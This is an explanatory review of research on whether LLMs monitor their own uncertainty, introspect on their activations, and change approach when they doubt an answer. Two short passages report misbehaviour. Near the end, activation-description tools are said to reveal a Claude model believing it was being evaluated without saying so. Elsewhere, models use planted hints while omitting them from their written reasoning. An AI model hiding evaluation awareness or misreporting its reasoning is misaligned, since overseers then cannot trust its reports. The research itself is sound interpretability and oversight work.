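In the Delegate Game, a model first sees a made-up record of earlier questions that shows how often its teammate was right. It then gets new questions and answers each one itself or hands it to the teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman could check this because each model had already been tested on the same questions. The 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, answered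 science and general-knowledge questions in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

A model could also do fairly well by delegating any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore adjusted for surface cues such as a question's topic and length, human difficulty ratings, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, a model's earlier result on a question was still weakly linked to its choice to answer or delegate. The partial correlation was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed a clear link on all four sets of questions.

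That test is demanding, since a model can't detect a wrong answer that it produced without any uncertainty. Ackerman also compared delegation with how widely each model's probabilities were spread over the multiple-choice options when it first answered. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this measure. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

Surface cues often predicted delegation just as well as the models' own uncertainty did, but nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the questions with a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those.

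Some models also hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, which Ackerman suspects is a product of their later training. An interim report on the project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead delegated too much. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate but could pass. So a model may have a usable signal but act on it too rarely or too often. Only one of the 17 models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

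In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its own answer would always avoid it. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have, and the models that did best in this game weren't always the ones that did well at delegating. Sensing that one can answer a question may therefore be a separate ability from knowing what one would answer. Similarly, people with a word on the tip of their tongue sense that they know it but can't recall it.

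### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Perhaps LLMs have a better signal than they show of when they are likely to be wrong, but have never learned to use it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) tested this by training ten small open-weight models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would pick the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept some topics out of training to use for testing.

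The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from almost zero (0.04) before training to 0.73 after it. Part of the increase may come from a change in measurement, because the trained models gave their estimates through a small added readout instead of in words. But the improvement is still large, and it held for every model and every set of questions.

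Yax and colleagues then looked at what the models had learned. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model finds all the options equally likely and 1 if it always picks the same one. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

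In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, even though its accuracy was close to zero on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The other models mostly behaved the same way. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on everything else. Across individual questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

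Yax and colleagues compare the accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge because the model learns from its results which kinds of sums it does well or badly, as an outside observer could. The consistency tracking is closer to first-person knowledge because it reflects how settled the model is on an answer, which is a signal available for any question. Consistency tracking also developed earlier in training. When they moved the readout to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

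This is why such a model misses its confident errors. Training text contains falsehoods as well as facts, and a model can learn both equally firmly. If one of the trader's models rounds 14 × 14 to 100 every time, confidence based on consistency will be high even though the answer is always wrong. This is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to revise its own heuristics, because a bad habit that the model applies every time needs revising more than an occasional slip does, and this kind of monitoring can't detect the errors that such a habit produces.

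The study is limited because the models were small and answered without reasoning first. Training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so strictly speaking, an altered copy of each model predicted what the original would do. Larger models that monitor themselves while they work might learn something more general, but these results don't suggest how they would detect a false belief that they hold firmly and consistently.

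### Keep or withdraw?

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, ran a broader test on 20 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. It has 524 items covering six kinds of task, such as learning made-up words, resisting distraction and comparing numbers. After answering, the model has to keep or withdraw its answer and then bet on it or decline to. The main measure is

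withdrawal difference = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 percentage points. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws them all scores 0.

Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on the five main tasks, although almost all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at 39 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32. Cacioli relates keeping everything to Nelson and Narens's idea of monitoring without control, which is possible, but a model with no monitoring at all would also keep everything.

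These classifications are fragile. Each model saw each item only once, and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Some scores are also based on very few errors. Sonnet 4.6's difference ranged from 8 points on the word-learning task to 93 on the number task, but it got only about two of the 88 number items wrong. The correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was 0.16, which suggests that they are roughly unrelated, although Cacioli describes the models' rankings on the two measures as largely inverted. Cacioli supports this description with the trivia study's early finding, which has since mostly disappeared.

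In the clearest result, 17 of the 20 models were confidently wrong on all six trick items in the word-learning task, keeping and betting on every wrong answer.

### Learning from past results

People tend to lower their estimate of how well they did after a hard quiz. Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with chatbots on trivia, predictions and image recognition. People adjusted their confidence after doing a task, while the chatbots often became more overconfident, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*. A Gemini model performed worst but estimated that it had done best. ChatGPT was closer to the human pattern.

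Liu and colleagues report a similar result from Barkan and colleagues. LLMs predicted their success on tasks better than chance, but their predictions didn't improve as they became more familiar with a task. Reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models did.

Debates can test a model's confidence without an answer key, since two opponents can't both be likely to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models and had each model privately rate its chance of winning after each of three rounds. Opponents often both gave themselves high chances. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, confidence also tended to rise as the debates went on.

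One plausible explanation is that a model's record of its own attempts doesn't show which of them failed. Unless someone marks the answers, the wrong ones in the context are fluent and look much like the right ones. People taking a quiz, by contrast, remember struggling with a question, and that memory is evidence of how they did.

These results may not hold for the newest models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 models released up to September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that the effect had largely disappeared, and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings included the tendency of models to abandon correct answers when challenged, so a 2025 result about overconfidence could easily be out of date too.

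### Later training and long reasoning

Developers often finetune a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu and colleagues list this method among the likely causes of overconfidence. RLHF can also change the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, so a measure of confidence that worked before RLHF may work less well afterwards.

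The damage isn't always large. Cacioli's trivia study tested Llama-3-8B before and after this later stage of training. On one set of questions, the earlier version's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about its answers and the later version's removed 26%. On the other set, the later version's confidence removed slightly more, 16% compared with 15%. Training can also help, as in work described by Liu and colleagues, where rewarding models for accurate self-assessment brought the uncertainty they expressed closer to their internal uncertainty.

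Some of LLMs' overconfidence comes from how people prompt them. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that when a model gives its confidence in one prompt and its answer in another, it is less overconfident and adjusts its confidence more to the difficulty of the question.

Long reasoning raises accuracy but can make self-assessment worse. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues that found this, and also found that training small models on the written reasoning of larger ones reduces the small models' sensitivity. Ackerman saw a related effect in the Delegate Game, where models in thinking mode ended up almost certain of one option, so their confidence varied little. By that point, the context contains a long argument for the answer, which may make the answer seem more likely to be correct than it is.

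But reasoning doesn't affect every model in the same way. In Cacioli's battery, DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers after reasoning at length, while the reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept nearly all of its answers. The version of Qwen without long reasoning was much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its withdrawal rate was 30 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with 1.5 points higher for the reasoning version.

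### Which model am I, and how good?

A model can also be wrong about what it is. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the instructions that normally include this information. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or size.

The models were also bad at estimating their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves about the same score. When Variengien let the models test themselves, with web access and the ability to run code, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from a model working out how recent its training data was and concluding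 that it must have been released after that date.

Variengien labels these "quick experimental results", so the details may not hold up, but the general finding isn't very surprising. Developers collect a model's training text before anyone has written about how good that model is, but after plenty of people have written about its predecessors. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-image on this older material more than on their own behaviour. Training on millions of hard tasks makes a model more capable, but doesn't necessarily give it any information about that improvement.

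Someone can underestimate their general ability and still be overconfident about particular answers. A good doctor, for example, may think she is average and still be too sure of a diagnosis. A model could also misjudge its overall ability but still be less confident on the questions it gets wrong, which is what matters for catching errors.

### Self-monitoring or surface cues?

A sceptic could explain much of this without self-monitoring. A question that looks hard usually is hard, and a model that has read about thousands of exams can guess which questions people get wrong. This explanation fits how models use cues in the Delegate Game and how they estimate their own ability from what they know about other models.

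Obvious cues don't explain everything, though. In the Delegate Game, the models' uncertainty still predicted their choices after Ackerman adjusted for those cues, although some unknown cue may remain. Yax and colleagues' models tracked how settled their own answers were, even on topics far from their training data. LLMs most likely have a real but rough signal of their own uncertainty, use it inconsistently, and combine it with guesses based on what looks difficult.

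LLMs can rely on cues and still monitor themselves, because human confidence also rests on cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Yax and colleagues also point to an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their visual judgments tracked the consistency of those judgments more closely than their accuracy. Nobody has direct access to the truth, so agreement with one's own beliefs may often be the best internal evidence that an answer is right.

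It matters more whether a cue is about the question, like its length, or about the model, like the consistency of its answers. Anyone can see a question's length, and an outsider could estimate consistency by asking the same question many times. Whether models can detect internal states that outsiders can't infer this way is a separate question, and Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls the current results "fairly messy".

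For errors that a model makes consistently, the best hope is probably third-person knowledge, which comes from seeing one's results. Yax and colleagues speculate that combining this knowledge with the general signal of uncertainty may be close to the best that self-monitoring can achieve. A scaffold could supply some of this knowledge without retraining, by keeping marked results for each type of task and showing them to the model. The trader's model would then have evidence that its multiplications often fail, however sure it is of the next one. Someone would need to have marked the earlier sums, and the evidence would help only if the model changed what it did as a result.

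## Can LLMs observe their own internal states?

The trader's model could learn from a record of marked sums that its multiplications often fail, but not that it rounds to the nearest ten. It would have to revise its method by trying changes and keeping those that bring its totals closer to the correct answers. This can work, since most of Siegler's second graders used the cancelling shortcut before they could describe it. But a model that could observe itself rounding could identify the step to change and the other sums to recheck.

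The internal states here are *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An LLM passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers for that token. Researchers can read these lists and have found that many properties of a text correspond to *directions*, which are weighted sums of the numbers. Establishing whether a model can detect what is in its own activations is much harder.

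### What an outsider could also work out

*Privileged access* is a way of knowing one's own states that observers don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. A person knows whether they are hungry without checking their own behaviour, while others have to go by outward signs. An LLM's correct report of its internal state doesn't prove privileged access, because the model may have inferred it from evidence anyone could see.

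For example, developers can set an LLM's *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of tokens is. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify the temperature it was set to. But when Song and colleagues asked for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reported a low temperature, so it was probably inferring the temperature from the style of the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, therefore counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

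*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, tested models for privileged access by asking about their own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character would be. After finetuning, models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second model had trained on examples of that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) notes that this advantage didn't appear before finetuning. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a negative result from another test, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The models' judgments tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

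Even Binder and colleagues' result has a modest explanation, which they acknowledge. A model could silently compute the answer it would give and read off the second character. This would require information that outsiders lack, but no information about how the model arrived at the answer.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a score computed from their own brain activity, such as a fear score while they look at pictures of spiders, and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. It has five steps:

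1. Take sentences in which someone describes doing something moral or immoral.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average one layer's activations over its tokens.
3. Choose a direction and compute how far the average lies along it.
4. Turn this score into a label, 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low.
5. Show the model up to 256 sentences with their labels, then a new sentence, and ask for its label.

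The score in step 3 is

score = v · h̄

where h̄ is the averaged list of activations and v is the direction. In a toy model with only three activations, h̄ might be (2, −1, 3) and v might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The score is then 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The prompt never explains what the labels mean, so the model has to infer the direction from the examples.

One of the directions best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were *principal components*. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy improved with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and did better on early components than on later ones, but it fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations.

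Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can control their activations. In one version, the model wrote a new sentence meant to produce a given label. In a harder version, the sentence was drawn at random from the dataset, so the model had to shift its activations without choosing the words. They measured control with Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores under the two opposite instructions, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Control was again best along the moral direction and better for early components than for late ones. It was much weaker when the model couldn't choose the words, and close to zero in the early layers. Larger models had more control, and when Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range.

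Researchers have concluded that models can report and control only a small "metacognitive space", which has far fewer dimensions than their activations. If so, a model could be using many heuristics that it cannot report.

### When the input gives the labels away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these experiments don't establish even this much. They set two conditions for introspection. The model must have privileged access to the state it reports, so it mustn't be able to work out the report from its input. It must also perform *second-order computation*, which means that something in the model must represent the state, and it isn't enough for the state to cause the report.

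The neurofeedback labels may fail the first condition. If label 1 mostly goes to moral sentences, a model can learn the labels from the sentences alone, without observing its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before computing the direction. The resulting direction in the model's activations was arbitrary, but a model that could observe those activations could in principle still have learned it. Accuracy fell to roughly what the model would get by always giving the more common label.

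Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the models or better. The task can therefore be done by reading the input, even with the principal components, which seem to make a fairer test because most have no obvious meaning.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for instance by saying that France's capital is Rome. The models had to predict which of three levels described the strength of their original belief. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier given only words such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The classifier had an advantage, though, because it was trained on many more examples than the 30 given to the model.

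Ji-An and colleagues could answer that the models failed because a direction based on shuffled labels probably captures little of the variation in the activations, and that they had already found such directions hard to report. However, this explanation still leaves no direction that the models can report and an outsider can't, which a case for privileged access needs. Ji-An and colleagues also disclaim any metacognitive ability in the models beyond ordinary in-context learning.

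The control results are ambiguous too. LLMs are known to choose words that fit a label. Shifting the activations for fixed words seems more like self-control, but an earlier instruction can change how a model processes later words without the model monitoring anything.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of visible clues by changing the activations directly. To get a pattern for "dust", Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Software then added this pattern to the activations in one layer while the model was answering a question:

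h ← h + α · v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the pattern for the concept, and α is the injection strength. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" on some trials, and asked whether it detected one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed an injected thought, and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, a model might write "dust" for no apparent reason, read the odd word in its own output, and infer that someone had tampered with it.

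With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The regular Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The models mostly missed weak injections, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

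The injections didn't seem to make the model more likely to answer yes in general. When Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, the number of yes answers didn't increase. The model also still detected 18% of injections when Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just so that it could talk about the concept. When Lindsey left out the prompt's explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

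Another of Lindsey's experiments tested an ability closer to what a self-revising system needs. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the word. It was apparently consulting its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own. A system could use this ability to separate its own mistakes from errors that came from elsewhere, although a simple check of whether the word fitted the earlier activations might produce the same result.

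### Noticing an injection and naming it

Other researchers soon found similar effects in open-weight models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it was processing an earlier part of its context. When they asked about it later, the model almost always denied that anything had happened, detecting only 0.3% of injections. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, but the final layers weakened it.

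The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. However, in a post about the paper, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the researchers report that vague, poetic or technically wrong explanations produced similar shifts. A model's reports about its internal states may therefore depend heavily on what its prompt and training encourage it to say.

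Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran a larger test, injecting 821 concepts into two open-weight models. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026) that Qwen3-235B flagged up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B flagged 31.7%, with no false alarms from either. These rates aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Lindsey also required the model to name the concept.

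Detecting an injection and naming it seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it, and often guess common words. Even a correct name may be a side effect of the injection, because an injected concept tends to appear in a model's answers to any question. Lindsey had earlier seen something similar with meaningless random patterns. Claude detected 9 of 100 at high strength, but the words it then gave, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had nothing obvious in common.

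商傳媒 also reports that a follow-up by Lindsey and colleagues found that the ability to detect anomalies develops when developers turn a raw model into a chatbot. This fits Lindsey's original results, in which raw models gave many false alarms and none did better than chance. Further training can greatly strengthen this ability. Singh and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms. But this training may have installed a specialized detector instead of improving the model's general knowledge of itself.

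Some critics doubt that the open-weight models are detecting anything. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injections also make these models answer yes to unrelated questions, and concludes that they fail its criteria for introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, found smaller shifts on their control questions than on the question about injections. A comment on the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a test in which the model has to identify which of five sentences received the injection, so a general tendency to answer yes wouldn't help.

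### Tampering, or just something odd?

Concept injection meets Singh and colleagues' first condition, since nothing in the input reveals the change, but they question whether it meets the second. If a model had a rule that produced "my activations were altered" whenever its activations were unusually large, it could detect injections reliably without representing its own state.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses "first-order leakage" for the alarm-like case, in which the changed state merely causes the report. In "second-order access", one part of the computation reads or summarizes another, so the report represents the change. Two models it tested scored exactly at chance on one of its detection tasks.

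Lindsey's random patterns are evidence against the simplest kind of alarm, one that responds only to a pattern's size. Such an alarm should detect a random pattern as often as a real concept of the same size, but the random patterns had to be larger and were still detected less often. A more complicated alarm, tuned to unusual combinations of activations, could still explain the results.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were really detecting tampering. They added a third kind of trial, "gaslighting", in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi and wants to relate everything to it, but do not change its activations. A model that detects tampering should distinguish these trials from injections, while one that only notices that something is odd should confuse the two.

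The models confused injections with prompt manipulation. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections in the original two-way test, but they also reported injections on gaslighting trials. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the two-way test but failed the three-way one, and Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

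This undermines the claim that models detect tampering, but it doesn't show that they can't introspect. Someone can notice that they keep thinking about sushi without knowing whether an advert prompted the thought. Singh and colleagues accept that a system might genuinely monitor its own state without being able to identify the cause. A model that passed their three-way test might also still be using a more sophisticated alarm.

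Lindsey had already conceded part of the objection. One of the original paper's criteria for introspective awareness is that the model internally represents the state as a state ("a thought about love", not just an impulse to say "love"), and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence of this. But the Claude models passed a related test. Lindsey injected a concept while they read an unrelated sentence, and all of them could still repeat the sentence and, when asked about their thoughts, named the concept well above chance. So they could distinguish an injected concept from the text they were reading, at least when the two were unrelated. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Lindsey's models because they had no access to the internals.

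*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests that the anomaly detector may have wider uses. After training models to report some of their own low-level signals, the researchers found that the components that detect anomalies were also responsible for these reports. They don't claim that models have privileged access without such training.

Shiller repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and is more sceptical. Other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on the companies that can examine the strongest models. The newest model in Lindsey's experiments was Claude Opus 4.1, which is now several generations old.

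For better evidence, Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses, for instance to hedge an answer or change what it does. For self-revision, the most important property is that the model uses the signal.

### Can a model report the method it used?

A model that can detect an inserted thought about dust may still be unable to report how it multiplies. To revise a heuristic by inspecting it, a model needs to report which procedure it followed or which factors it weighed.

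The best evidence that models can observe their own internal states comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues call "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each shopping for something different, such as a condo or a refrigerator. Every option had five numerical attributes, and each person was randomly assigned an importance score between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The models trained on 5,000 example choices but never saw these scores.

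The models learned the preferences well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the intended weights and the weights that best explained their new choices. In a separate conversation, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and versions without the preference training guessed no better than chance. Training the models on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on new kinds of choices. It also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't given them, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

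So a model can describe part of how it decides, and practice improves its descriptions. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the first round of training may also have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then recalled without observing its own decisions. The model might be like a shopper who knows she cares about price without having watched herself choose. Stored self-knowledge could be nearly as useful as observation for revising heuristics, as long as it stays accurate. If later training changed the model's choices but not its stored facts about them, its reports would become wrong.

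An LLM may report its steps accurately for one arithmetic problem and inaccurately for another. Ji-An and colleagues describe two examples from research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by 5 and round down, the model gave the right answer and correctly reported its intermediate steps. It also added 36 and 59 correctly, partly through a mechanism that responds to sums near 92. But when asked how it had done the sum, it left out this mechanism and described steps it hadn't taken.

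Scientific American reports that when Claude explained how it had solved an equation, it likewise gave a textbook method that didn't match what it had actually done. Lindsey comments in the article that people may not know how they do mental arithmetic either. A model has read many descriptions of how to add but probably none of its own unusual method, so it would naturally give the textbook account.

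Models can also fail to mention what influenced their answers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them only a minority of the time. Similarly, the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

If the trader asked her model to improve its multiplication, it might therefore rewrite the long multiplication it reports using and leave its rounding shortcut unchanged. The new instructions could still help if they got it to write out the steps instead of using the shortcut. But its description of its method would be a poor guide to what needed fixing, so someone would have to test the change on actual multiplication problems.

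A separate program might detect internal states that the model can't report. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. Independent methods supported these findings. Such checks matter because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. A scaffold could pass these descriptions back to the model as evidence about its own methods.

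## Do LLMs change their approach when self-monitoring says they should?

Evidence about how well its methods work helps a model only if the model then changes its approach. LLMs have at least a rough signal of when they are likely to be wrong, but whether they respond by slowing down, checking a step or trying another method depends a good deal on the task and on the code around the model.

### How a one-way network can loop

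An LLM may seem unable to change its method when it detects a problem, because information passes through its layers only from first to last as it produces each token. By the time a late layer detects the problem, the early layers have already finished. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues mention this missing feedback in *Imagining and building wise machines* when they discuss why LLMs might struggle with metacognition.

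The text provides a way around this. The model reads back each token it has written, so the last layer's result re-enters the first layer as a word. Suppose a model has to price 14 crates at 14 euros each and writes out its reasoning:

1. It writes that 10 × 10 is 100.
2. It reads this back and writes that the estimate must be too low, because it rounded both numbers down.
3. It reads both lines and writes that it will multiply exactly.
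4. It writes that 14 × 10 is 140 and 14 × 4 is 56, which makes 196.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, the second line is monitoring and the third is control. The same weights produce all four lines, so the model acts as the object level and the meta-level in turn. If it had to give the total immediately, it would have much less opportunity to flag a problem with its estimate.

A check that a model writes out may not affect its answer, though. Models sometimes describe steps they didn't take, and a promise to double-check can be just a phrase that often appears in reasoning. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, suggest testing this by changing the result of a check in the text and seeing whether the answer changes too.

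Some new models may also loop internally. The newsletter Latent Space describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which probably means it runs some layers more than once for each token. Such a model could do part of its checking without writing it out.

### Learning that lasts as long as the text

A model can also pick up a new procedure from its context. Suppose the trader pastes in five old bills, each showing the rounded estimate, the correct total and the gap between them. When she asks about a sixth, the model may well multiply exactly, although nobody has changed its weights. This is called in-context learning. Van Duijn and colleagues note that learning during use has a growing role in LLMs, where the emphasis was once on learning during training.

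In-context learning can go further than correction, because the model may also use the better method on sums that aren't among the examples. But the change ends with the context, and it may end sooner. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a very long job the scaffold has to drop or summarize older material, and the lesson about rounding may be lost.

An LLM can change its approach in the middle of a task and keep the new approach for a while. Several recent experiments tested whether it does so when it should.

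### Confidence that doesn't guide effort

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before solving each problem, a model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer, and it was not allowed to calculate first. After answering, it rated how sure it was. The researchers borrowed the names "feeling of knowing" and "judgment of learning" for these ratings, although the second is just confidence in an answer.

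Most models were more accurate on problems where they reported high confidence. If they were acting on this signal, we would expect them to reason for longer when their confidence was low. The models did not do this consistently. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they reported high confidence, as expected, but several open-weight models wrote more.

The paper's title is therefore a little unfair to the Claude models. Length is also a crude measure of effort, since a model could respond to doubt by switching to a better method that takes no longer. Still, a person who spent extra time on the questions they were surest of would waste much of it.

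### Letting a harness decide

Cao and colleagues then built a scaffold, which they call a metacognitive harness, to act on the ratings for the model. It works as follows:

1. The model rates its feeling of knowing.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small statistical classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or order another attempt.
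4. For another attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, its ratings and its reasons for doubt, along with an instruction to try a different method. It doesn't see its earlier reasoning, which might draw it back into the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model reads the reasoning behind each of them and picks one answer.

The researchers trained the classifier on 100 separate problems because the same rating can mean different things from different models. For example, suppose a model gives an answer ratings of 0.8 and 0.9. If such answers were right 85% of the time in training, the classifier accepts the answer. If answers with ratings of 0.4 and 0.5 were right only 35% of the time, those ratings trigger a retry. In the version that Cao and colleagues analyzed in detail, the classifier accepted an answer only if its estimated probability of being right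 was at least 70%.

They used the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and didn't retrain the model. Its accuracy rose on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | One attempt | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert-level science and mathematics) | 668 | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 388 | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| R-Bench-V (reasoning with images) | 803 | 36.1% | 41.1% |
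| All three | 1,859 | 48.3% | 56.9% |

The harness made 2.4 attempts per question on average and cost $0.78, compared with $0.29 for a single attempt. Making four attempts at every question and having an LLM choose the final answer cost $1.42 and reached only 53.7% accuracy. The gains came where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems with low first ratings but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those with high ratings.

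The LLM does the monitoring here, but the classifier does most of the controlling. It decides whether the model should try a new method, and the model chooses which one. The harness corrects answers and may prompt the model to select another method, but it doesn't revise any heuristic, because the model and classifier are the same on the next problem.

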